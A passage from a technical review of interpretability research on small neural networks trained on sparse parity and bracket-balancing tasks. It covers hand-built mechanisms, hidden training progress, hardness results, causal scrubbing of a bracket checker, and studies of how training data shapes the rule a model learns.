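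The bracket circuit stores its result as the size of one number, while Haiku represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A single number would have to keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish, and it could not be rotated as the second step requires. Someone who expected a simple counter could easily miss the curve, because a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. Gurnee and colleagues started with such probes and made little progress until they used an automated method to find meaningful directions in the activations.

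It is less clear how much the shape of the curve matters in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) took another model with a similar spiral and removed the directions that define it. Line-breaking errors barely changed at normal line widths but increased as the lines got wider.

The Haiku account is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words made of more than one token.

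## Sparse parity

A counting model has to report how many tokens match. A parity model needs only whether that number is odd or even, but in sparse parity it must first find out which positions to count. A common version has n = 40 bits, of which k = 3 matter. The number of possible sets of three positions is

40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880.

When the inputs are uniformly random, a set of bits that leaves out even one relevant bit gives no information about the label, so nothing a learner computes from that set can predict the label better than a coin toss. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃, with each bit written as +1 or −1. If we fix every bit except x₃, then x₃ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the label is too. The same argument works for x₁ and x₂, and for any number k of relevant bits.

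This depends on the inputs being uniform. If each bit were +1 with 90% probability, someone who knew two of the three relevant bits could predict the label 90% of the time by assuming the third was +1.

Twenty random examples are usually enough to identify the correct set, so lack of data is not the main difficulty. Each wrong set agrees with the label on half of all inputs, so after 20 examples only about 9,879 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.01 wrong sets remain on average. A program could try all 9,880 sets. Gradient descent instead changes the weights a little at a time, so it needs small changes to produce a detectable improvement.

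### A mechanism worked out by hand

One attention head and one MLP are enough for k = 3. The head gives a third of its attention to each relevant position and outputs the average of the three bits. Multiplying by 3 gives their sum, X. Changing a +1 to a −1 lowers X by 2 and flips the parity, so the parity is a zigzag function of X.

For k = 2, the sum is −2, 0 or 2, and |X| − 1 gives the correct answers 1, −1 and 1. For k = 3, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, give a construction with four hidden neurons, one of which is a constant:

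parity = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1).

| Relevant bits equal to −1 | X | ReLU(X − 1) | ReLU(X + 1) | ReLU(−X − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 (even) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 (odd) |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (even) |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 (odd) |

In the example from the first section, the input was 1 1 0 0 1 0 and positions 2, 3 and 5 mattered. The bits at those positions become −1, +1 and −1, so X = −1 and the answer is even.

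A real head always gives some attention to the other 37 positions. Suppose they get a share δ in total and the three relevant positions split the rest equally. The MLP then receives (1 − δ)X plus an error of at most 3δ in size. The formula changes sign at −2, 0 and 2. The strictest condition comes from X = ±3, which requires 3(1 − δ) − 3δ > 2, so the model is right on every input if δ is less than 1/6. A researcher could check this from the attention weights without running any of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) inputs.

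The MLP is essential here because, without one, a single layer would need at least one head for each relevant bit, by an argument in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026).

The MLP could also work as a lookup table, with one neuron for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of the relevant bits. Merrill and colleagues also describe this version and a variant that needs only six neurons. With ten relevant bits, a full lookup table needs 1,024 neurons, while a zigzag needs about ten.

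### Progress before accuracy rises

Accuracy on sparse parity typically stays at chance for a long time and then jumps. Barak and colleagues studied this in many kinds of network, mostly MLPs, on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. For each combination of settings, at least 5 of 25 runs with a suitable learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The evidence for transformers was weaker, since the researchers tested only a simplified one, and it needed batches of at least 16 examples.

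Training does not seem to find the right weights by trying them more or less at random. If it did, some runs should succeed very early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. With a simple loss, the first training step changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average of

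label × xᵢ

over all inputs, with inactive cases counted as zero. If the label is x₁x₂, then label × x₁ is just x₂, because x₁² = 1. A bit is more likely to be +1 when most bits are +1, so this average is positive. For an irrelevant bit such as x₃, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which has a weaker relationship with the majority. With five bits in total, the averages are 3/16 for each relevant bit and −1/16 for each irrelevant one. Training therefore begins to favour the relevant bits at once, although a single neuron of this kind cannot compute parity and its accuracy does not improve.

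The difference shrinks quickly as n and k grow, and detecting it takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples. The full proof covers MLPs when k is even, the starting weights are of a particular kind and the batches are very large. In practice, networks also learned with small batches, which the proof does not explain.

This suggests a *hidden progress measure*, a quantity that improves while accuracy does not. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily during the plateau, and its growth differed between networks learning the task and networks trained on random labels.

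Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for hidden progress in both MLPs and transformers, including on the task with 40 bits, three of them relevant. They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the final activations for different answers. Across three algorithmic tasks, 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. The activations for different answers also moved apart differently in the two architectures. This difference is a reason not to assume that a transformer uses an MLP's mechanism, but it does not identify the mechanism in either.

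### The sparse subnetwork in MLPs

Merrill and colleagues trained MLPs with 1,000 hidden neurons on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, again with n = 40 and k = 3. The networks reached 100% training accuracy early but stayed near chance on new inputs until much later, a pattern called *grokking*.

The researchers repeatedly removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights to find the smallest network that still made the same predictions. Before test accuracy jumped, this *active subnetwork* contained many neurons. Afterwards, it contained six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

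These few neurons had ordinary weights that began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while most of the other neurons' weights shrank towards zero. The small group matched the full network's predictions only from the jump onwards, and the remaining neurons came to match them less well. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalises.

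The pruning results are good evidence that a small group of neurons comes to dominate the network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues believe that growth in these neurons' weights causes the jump, but this is less certain. An experiment that kept those weights from growing would test it more directly.

The subnetworks match the six- and eight-neuron lookup constructions in size, and no run produced the four-neuron zigzag. Merrill and colleagues speculate that the networks use lookup tables. A neuron count is very weak evidence for a particular algorithm, since six neurons can compute parity in other ways.

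### Attention in trained transformers

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers based on GPT-2. With 30 bits and new examples at every step, the number of examples required grew exponentially with k.

They also measured how concentrated each head's attention was. With three relevant bits, accuracy jumped as attention became concentrated on a few positions. Hidden progress was clearer on a harder task with 20 bits, six of them relevant. When a four-layer model was trained repeatedly on 50,000 examples, its loss stayed flat for a long time while its attention gradually narrowed, and then its accuracy jumped to 100%. With a million training examples, attention stayed spread out and the model failed to learn the task.

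More data made the task harder. Wen and colleagues suggest that sparse attention helps the optimisation, but this does not explain why the smaller training set produced sparse attention.

### Parity over all the bits

In full parity, every bit matters. There is only one candidate set, so the model has nothing to search for, but transformers still find the task hard, especially on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with *average sensitivity*, the average number of bits whose reversal changes the answer:

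| Task | Average sensitivity with n bits |
|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 |
| Sparse parity | k |
| Majority | roughly proportional to √n |
| Full parity | n |

As in counting, averaging reduces the effect of each bit as the input grows, so flipping one bit changes the average by only 2/n. The answer still has to change every time, so later parts of the network have to magnify the difference, either with large weights or with layer normalisation. This also magnifies small errors in the network's weights.

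A transformer that computes full parity therefore sits in a *sharp minimum*, where tiny changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough inputs, this holds for any transformer whose sensitivity grows in proportion to n, provided its vectors are large relative to its number of layers. Even if training came close to a solution that worked at every length, a slight error in the weights would make the model fail on long inputs. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' parity model, which failed on long inputs.

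In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for full parity. For the other functions tested, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In models trained on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. The theory covers only very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes.

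Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute full parity at every length, whatever its weights, because its average sensitivity can grow only slightly faster than √n. If a one-layer model appears to have learned full parity, its mechanism must therefore fail at some length. This limit does not affect the one-layer mechanism for k = 3, whose sensitivity is always 3. Earlier constructions compute full parity with two layers, but they rely on impractical assumptions, such as position information that depends on the input's length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues gave a four-layer construction that does not need these assumptions.

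### Writing out intermediate steps

Transformers learn parity much more easily if they output intermediate results, often called a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) compared training with and without these steps, using a one-layer transformer and 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, with up to 32 relevant bits.

Without supervision of the steps, the model failed completely. Its attention became nearly uniform, and its output stayed close to 0, halfway between the two answers. With 32 relevant bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate sets. On average, the part of the gradient that depends on which of N sets is correct is at most about 1/√N of the gradient's size. This limit is 1 part in 99 for the task with 9,880 sets but 1 part in 1.4 billion here, so very small errors can hide that part of the gradient.

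When it writes intermediate steps, the model multiplies the bits in pairs. For relevant bits a, b, c and d, it writes ab, then cd, then the product of the two. At each step, the head only has to find two positions. The first step has 2,016 possible pairs among the 64 bits, and a pair that gives the correct intermediate result stands out clearly in the gradient. A fixed function then turns the average of the two values into their product, just as |X| − 1 gives the product when X is their sum.

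This worked when the researchers supplied the correct earlier results during training. When the model had to rely on its own earlier results, mistakes spread through the chain and the final answer never improved. The researchers solved this problem by adding a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

Wen and colleagues had the model write out the running product of the relevant bits, so it has to find only one new position at each step. For the relevant bits −1, +1 and −1, the running products are −1, −1 and +1. On 100-bit inputs, a one-layer model with a single head and no written steps failed to learn the task within 10 million examples once k, the number of relevant bits, reached 4. With the steps, it learned every task they tried, with k between 20 and 100.

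Computing parity in steps also removes the sharpness that makes full parity hard. Each result depends only on the previous result and one bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with input length. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

Several theoretical results extend this approach. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) covers both reinforcement learning and training on worked examples. According to *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), written steps let a model trained on about d log d of the k-bit parities on d bits learn the whole family. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer without softmax that learns parity while training gradually removes the written steps.

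A model that writes out its steps is a different test case for interpretability from one that answers directly, because much of its mechanism is visible in the text and each pass through the network does only a small part of the computation.

### What the hardness results assume

"Parity is hard to learn" can refer to several different results:

| Result | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries | It receives only noisy averages over the data | Unconditional |
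| A polynomial number of gradient steps is not enough (Kim and Suzuki) | k grows in proportion to the input length, and gradient errors can be the worst possible | Unconditional |
| The number of examples grows exponentially with k (Wen and colleagues) | Training has limited memory and makes a fixed number of passes over the data | Unconditional |
| Full parity requires sharp minima (Hahn and Rofin) | Inputs are very long | Unconditional |
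| One layer cannot compute full parity (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | The model has a fixed size and must work at every length | Unconditional |
| Every algorithm needs time that grows roughly as n to a multiple of k | Some labels are wrong at random | Conjecture, still standing |

The unconditional results hold only under their stated conditions. For example, Wen and colleagues' transformers could not learn one task with a single pass over the training data, but learned it with repeated passes over a small training set. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits in polynomial time, so the difficulty in that case comes from gradient-based learning rather than the task itself.

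The conjecture in the last row is one of several related assumptions about parity with noisy labels. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) still calls the hardness of the general problem a common assumption in cryptography. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) points out that the version with only k relevant bits is easier, but nobody appears to have refuted the conjecture for that version.

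In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes a version of the new algorithm for sparse equations over bits. Those equations must hold exactly, whereas noisy parity allows some to be wrong. None of the results in the table relies on the hypothesis.

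### How well do we know the mechanism?

A parity mechanism has two parts, selecting the relevant bits and combining them. The evidence for selection is much stronger.

A model that ignores one of the relevant bits gets only about half of random inputs right, so a perfect score on even 100 of them makes it practically certain that the output depends on every relevant bit. A perfect score does not show which component selects the relevant bits, or that the other bits never affect the output.

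The best evidence on how transformers select the relevant bits comes from a one-layer model that Wen and colleagues trained with written steps on 40-bit inputs, with 20 relevant bits. On a sample input, each step attended mainly to the one position it needed. They also proved that a simplified transformer learns almost exactly this pattern. For models that answer directly, they measured only how concentrated attention was, not whether it fell on the right positions. Patching the attention in these models would be a useful next step.

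We know much less about how trained networks combine the bits than about how they select them. Kim and Suzuki chose the function that combines the bits in their transformer, so the model only had to learn which bits to select. The explanation that Merrill and colleagues' MLPs combine the bits by lookup is based on the number of neurons.

Attention to the right positions would not show how the model computes parity either. If a head puts weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 on the three relevant bits, each of the eight combinations produces a different average, and the MLP could then look up the answer. Equal weights would be more consistent with a zigzag function, which alternates between two values as the number of 1s increases.

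Swapping two relevant bits with opposite values could show whether a small network uses a zigzag mechanism or a lookup table. The sum stays the same, so every neuron in a zigzag mechanism should keep its activation, while in a lookup table one neuron should switch off and another should switch on. Patching the neuron that switches off with its value from the swapped input should then disrupt the lookup table's answer, but the same kind of patch should have no effect in a zigzag mechanism. With k = 3, a researcher could test all eight combinations of the relevant bits in a few minutes, repeating each with different values for the irrelevant bits.

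### Several parities in one network

In *multitask sparse parity*, one network learns several parities. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a version with 12 data bits in three groups of four, plus three control bits that indicate which group's parity to report. The networks are MLPs with 16 to 256 hidden neurons. The paper uses them to study sparse autoencoders, which are trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few recognisable features.

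This task looks like a good test for decomposition methods, which try to split a network into separate mechanisms, because there are only 3 × 2¹² = 12,288 possible inputs and researchers know which bits matter for each one. The network's size can also rule out some explanations of how it solves the task. A zigzag needs four neurons per group, or 12 in total. A lookup table with one neuron per combination needs 48, or 24 if it lists only the even combinations. A network that solves the task with 16 hidden neurons therefore cannot be using either lookup table.

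Recent decomposition methods have often used other test cases. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses four small models that copy their inputs, apply linear maps or compute squares. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) includes a model trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. It was at first unclear whether the model's output matrix contained a separate mechanism for each input or a single mechanism for all of them. An earlier method had supported separate mechanisms, but the new method found a single one.

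Multitask parity could easily raise the same problem. The task has three separate parities, but a trained network may use the same neuron for more than one of them. A method that fails to find three separate mechanisms might therefore be describing the network correctly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses the known tasks only to set an upper limit on the number of meaningful features to expect in a network, which is safer than assuming that each task has its own mechanism.

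## Deciding whether brackets balance

A bracket checker can score well by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets without checking their order, whereas a sparse-parity model that ignores one relevant bit does no better than chance. On random strings of 40 brackets, comparing the counts gives the right answer about 88% of the time and fails only when the counts are equal but the order is wrong. Researchers have studied what trained checkers do beyond counting by analyzing one model's internals in detail and by comparing hundreds of models trained on the same data.

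### A checker that reads from right to left

Redwood Research analyzed a model with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It was trained on 100,000 strings of up to 40 brackets, mostly random ones, plus some that had fooled other models. It has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole string, and it gives its answer at a marker before the first bracket. The researchers tested their explanation of the model only on random strings, 26% of which were balanced. The model is 99.99% accurate on these but does less well on trickier strings.

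The proposed mechanism relies on pᵢ, the share of opening brackets in the part of the string that runs from position i to the end. A string is balanced if p₁ is exactly 1/2 and no pᵢ is above 1/2:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pᵢ for `(()())` | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| pᵢ for `())(()` | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The second string has equal counts, but p₄ is 2/3 because nothing closes the bracket at position 4. The network carries out the test in three steps:

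1. **Computing the shares.** At each position, a head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over that bracket and all later ones, so its output encodes pᵢ. I'll call it the *suffix head*.
2. **Turning shares into flags.** The MLPs in the first two layers check at position 1 whether the counts are equal. At every position, they also check whether pᵢ is at most 1/2.
3. **Collecting the results.** Two *count heads*, one in the second layer and one in the third, copy the result from position 1 to the marker. A *nesting head* in the third layer looks for positions where the share is too high. If either test fails, the model answers "unbalanced".

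The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one. This check is redundant because a string that starts with `)` always fails one of the other tests.

The weights provide good evidence for the first step. When the suffix head reads from an opening bracket, its attention depends on positions and the length of the string, but hardly at all on which kinds of bracket it reads. Each opening bracket contributes roughly the same vector h wherever it stands, and each closing bracket contributes a vector in almost exactly the opposite direction. The head's output is therefore about

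pᵢ·h + (1 − pᵢ)·(−h) = (2pᵢ − 1)·h,

which is zero when half the brackets are opening ones and changes direction on either side of that point. This analysis covers only positions with an opening bracket, but those are enough to check the rule. Going from right to left, the share can first rise above 1/2 only at an opening bracket, and a string that starts with a closing bracket is unbalanced anyway.

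### What each refinement changed

Redwood Research tested the account with causal scrubbing, which swaps every activation that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The first version described only the three heads that write to the marker, and later versions added detail:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count heads compare the counts and the nesting head checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
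| The count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The nesting head combines a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with the shares corrected for stray attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything combined, including how the count heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Before scrubbing, the researchers had measured how strongly each head pushed the answer in either direction. If the count head in the third layer only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, it should have pushed every string with equal counts towards "balanced". But it pushed many of them towards "unbalanced", in particular those that begin with `)`. The first hypothesis allowed a balanced string to receive this head's output from a string like `)(()`, which made the model answer "unbalanced". Ruling out such swaps halved the loss on balanced strings, from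 1.31 to 0.65, and raised the overall score from 88% to 93%. The original score didn't reveal the mistake because scrubbing penalises a wrong variable only slightly if it nearly always agrees with the right one.

The researchers then specified that the count heads depend only on the first bracket and the suffix head's output at position 1, and this more detailed claim scored 88%. When they instead took the suffix head's output from a random string, the score fell to 84%, a surprisingly small drop if this head supplies the count. A likely reason is that the two tests overlap. For example, half of all random strings end in an opening bracket, so they fail the nesting test immediately. When the researchers replaced the suffix head's output with the formula above, the score stayed at 88%.

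**From 93% to 77%.** The next hypothesis was that the only thing that matters about the nesting head's input at each position is whether pᵢ is too high there. Scrubbing could then take each position's activation from a different string, using up to 40 strings. But some activations from positions where pᵢ is not too high still carry traces of a failure elsewhere in their original string, and a single trace may be enough to make the nesting head reject. If 5% of activations carried such a trace, a set of 40 would include none of them only 13% of the time. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, which means the model typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 3%.

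**From 77% to 84%.** The suffix head also gives a little attention to earlier brackets. If a share b of its attention goes to them, it computes

adjusted share = b × (share of opening brackets before position i) + (1 − b) × pᵢ.

The new hypothesis used this quantity in place of pᵢ, which removed many of the swaps that carried traces of an earlier failure. It might seem that the stray attention would make the model's test incorrect, but it does not affect strings with equal counts. In those, the shares before and after the dividing point average to 1/2 when weighted by length. If w is the fraction of the string that comes before position i, it follows that

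adjusted share − 1/2 = (1 − b/w) × (pᵢ − 1/2).

In this model b is always smaller than w, so both sides have the same sign and the test gives the same result. The adjusted test can miss a failure when the counts are unequal, as in `)))))(`, but the count heads reject those strings anyway.

The researchers tested a more detailed version of the 77% hypothesis, in which they split the input at each position into several terms and took the terms from different strings. This version scored 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should normally score lower. They rejected the result because mixing the terms had diluted the traces of failure.

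The combined score is 72%. The final loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses for the two halves of the account, 0.53 and 0.68. Some of this loss probably comes from a pathway the account omits. The count head in the third layer rejects about half of the strings that pass both of its own checks and fail only the nesting test, so it must be using other information. Early evidence suggests that the other head in the second layer detects some nesting failures and sends this information to the count head through position 1. The account also doesn't explain how individual MLP neurons turn the shares into flags.

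### Worse than a constant guess

A program that never reads the string could assign every string a 26% chance of being balanced. Its average loss would be

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57,

which is less than half the final scrubbed loss of 1.22. Redwood Research measured loss recovered against shuffled answers, which have a loss of 4.30. On that scale the constant guess scores 1 − 0.57/4.30, or about 87%, compared with 72% for the most detailed account of the model.

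Only the 93% hypothesis clearly beats the constant guess. The first hypothesis has a loss of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.04, which is too close to the constant guess's loss to tell which is better. If we rescale the scores so that the constant guess gets 0%, the five scores in the table become about 9%, 48%, −69%, −19% and −113%.

One of the researchers raised this objection in a reply to the team's write-up and accepted that the write-up should have included the comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing gives the model real activations from other strings, so the model remains extremely confident even when the swaps lead it to the wrong answer, whereas a constant guess never makes a confident mistake. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's confidence would alone make it much better than the constant guess.

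The reported accuracy allows a rough check. The fully scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Suppose we keep only the model's yes-or-no answers and give each one a probability of 82%. The loss is then

−(0.82 × ln 0.82 + 0.18 × ln 0.18) ≈ 0.47.

This beats 0.57, so the scrubbed model retains some information about the strings. But it closes only about 18% of the gap between the constant guess and the original model. A rescaling that used the model's varying confidence might close more of it.

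The researchers used shuffled answers as a baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and someone with no explanation might suppose that the guesses are unrelated to the strings. This is a reasonable zero point for that question, but it makes the percentages look much more impressive than they are. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that numbers worse than a constant guess would need very extensive justification before anyone else should care about them.

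One of the method's creators later called such explanations "partially correct" and said the project mainly contributed negative results about interpretability. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after the project.

We know much more about checkers built by hand. The cookbook by Yang and colleagues gives a two-layer construction that works from left to right, much like the two-layer scheme in the first section. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) formally verifies this construction. Redwood Research's model has much the same outline, but it also has a redundant test, stray attention and probably a second way to detect nesting failures, so the outline alone leaves out a good deal of what the trained network does.

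### 270 models and three kinds of behaviour

Redwood Research's random training strings included some with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so learning about nesting could improve its model's accuracy in training. Li and colleagues used such strings only for testing, so on their training data a *counting rule*, which only compares the totals, worked as well as the full *nesting rule*.

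The 270 models came from 18 designs. Each design had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. Li and colleagues trained each design 15 times, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data.

| Layers | Models | Accepted all 1,000 misnested strings | Rejected at least 90% | Judged by the first bracket |
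|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The models form three clusters, but those in the nesting cluster follow the nesting rule only approximately, and only three of the 270 models rejected every misnested string. Most two-layer models tended towards the nesting rule, while three-layer models varied widely. The number of heads made no significant difference. For some designs, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data shifted the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

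All 18 models that judged strings by their first bracket had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that this shortcut was useful early in training and that the models later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. In support of this, many one-layer models passed through a stage where their scores on the misnested strings matched what the shortcut would produce, and weight decay seems to remove the shortcut.

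A model could also produce this behaviour without a separate suppression mechanism, by adding a strong signal for unequal counts to a weak signal for the first bracket. On an ordinary unbalanced string, the counts differ and the count signal decides the answer. When the counts are equal, the count signal is zero and the first bracket decides. The model would therefore accept balanced strings, which start with an opening bracket, and its answer on a misnested string with equal counts would depend only on the first bracket. Researchers could look for the two signals by patching them separately.

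### Predicting the rule from attention

Researchers usually test an interpretation by predicting what will happen when they change something inside the model. Li and colleagues instead tried to predict how a model would treat unfamiliar strings by observing its attention on familiar ones.

They looked for heads whose attention separates *violations* from other brackets. A violation is a position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third position of `())(()`. The researchers counted a head as tracking violations if, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, every violation got more attention from the end marker than every other bracket, or the other way round. They found two main types:

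- A *violation-detecting* head always gives more attention to the violations.
- A *sign-matching* head attends to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other brackets if it is not. Misnested strings with equal counts never end in a violation, so on those it should attend to the other brackets.

No one-layer model had either type of head, which fits their failure to learn the nesting rule. Of the deeper models with at least one such head, 96% rejected more than half of the misnested strings. But about a third of the deeper models that rejected more than half of these strings had no such head, possibly because fairly uniform attention can also support the nesting rule.

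Li and colleagues also tested this on models that were not used to build the prediction. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model from the nesting cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | New models, familiar designs | New models, unfamiliar designs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
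| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar designs, the training settings predict a model's behaviour better than its attention does, so there is no need to look inside the model. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings predict almost nothing, but attention still helps. General statistics, such as how much attention falls on the end of the string, predicted behaviour slightly better than the heads that track violations. Because these statistics make no use of the nesting rule, successful prediction does not show that the interpretation of those heads is correct.

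### When ablation strengthens the rule

If these heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should make the model worse at applying it. Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly and tested the model again. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer misnested strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching pattern correlates with the nesting rule but seems to interfere with it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave similar results.

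These results depend on which strings the researchers used to classify the heads. The surprising improvement appeared when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the misnested strings. When they used ordinary strings instead, as in the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. This is partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to attending to violations on the misnested ones. The results therefore don't show that the heads used for the predictions generally suppress the rule.

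Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay makes these heads more common, so, unlike the first-bracket shortcut, they are probably not left over from early training.

Forcing uniform attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of only 0.6%. Across models, the correlation between the effects on ordinary and misnested strings was just 0.24. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings might therefore ablate a head, see no change and wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since ablation typically changed only about ten answers per 1,000 ordinary strings, but the effects clearly differed in size. The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings.

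The same study included 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. Their training data also fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary there. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which rule a model would use on new sentences, but ablating them had almost no effect. Li and colleagues therefore present the interference in bracket models as proof that such interference can occur, not as a general pattern.

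They argue that prediction is a useful goal even when the observed structure does not cause the behaviour. A reliable warning sign can help someone predict whether a checker will fail on misnested strings, even if they don't know how the sign arises. But testing an interpretability method requires a known explanation to compare its results with, and for most of these models we know roughly which rule they follow but not the steps by which they apply it. Li and colleagues have released all 270 models with their data and code, so other researchers could apply causal scrubbing to a model from each cluster.

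### Changing the training data to choose the rule

The simplest way to make a model learn to check nesting, rather than just compare bracket counts, is to train it on misnested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet tried to influence which rule a model learns using only strings on which the two rules agree. They call the general approach *patterning*. It involves working out which training data would produce a desired behaviour, the reverse of interpretability, which works out what a trained model has learned.

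The method depends on how tightly each solution constrains the network's weights. A solution has plenty of slack if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. Wang and Murfet measure this with the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when there is more slack. In Bayesian learning theory, if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with more slack is favoured. Ordinary training may behave similarly, but this is still a hypothesis.

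Changing the training data changes the slack. Wang and Murfet estimated how much extra copies of each string would tighten the counting solution and the nesting solution. To favour nesting, the simplest version of their method changes a string's weight in proportion to

(how much it tightens counting) − (how much it tightens nesting).

They made these measurements on 30 models that ranged from pure counting to almost perfect nesting. Two kinds of string stood out:

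- *Almost nested* strings would be balanced without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. These tighten the nesting solution.
- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their depth is below zero more often than above it, as in `))()()`. These seemed to tighten the counting solution.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them does not directly indicate which rule to follow. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each version of the data. Models trained on the original data rejected an average of 31% of the misnested test strings. With extra almost-nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. With extra almost-equal strings, it rose to 49.7%. These averages combine models that reject nearly everything with others that reject almost nothing, so they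 only roughly correspond to the share of models that learned nesting.

In the first case, the added strings tightened the nesting solution and left the counting solution almost unchanged, as the theory predicted. In the second, the almost-equal strings also had the intended effect on behaviour, but the solutions did not change as predicted. The strings were supposed to tighten the counting solution, but they loosened both, nesting more than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

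This is good evidence that the mix of training strings affects which rule a model learns, but weaker evidence that the theory can predict how. The main experiments compare the two altered data sets only with the original. A further comparison, with near-miss strings chosen by intuition added to the training data, would show how much the compute-intensive measurements contribute. The method also needs examples of models that follow each rule, which Wang and Murfet identified by testing models on the misnested strings kept out of training.

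A bracket-checking test needs unbalanced strings chosen as carefully as the balanced ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids the need for unbalanced strings by training models to list every token that could legally come next. A string is balanced exactly when each of its tokens, including the end marker, is on the list for its position, so a model that predicts these lists perfectly can also check whether a string balances.

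However, a predictor of this kind may work quite differently inside. It does not need an equivalent of the nesting head, because each token is compared with the list outside the network.

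## Matching several types of bracket

When a string has several types of bracket, a model that predicts the next token has to know which bracket to close as well as the depth. After `[(){[]`, for example, the next bracket to close is the `{`.

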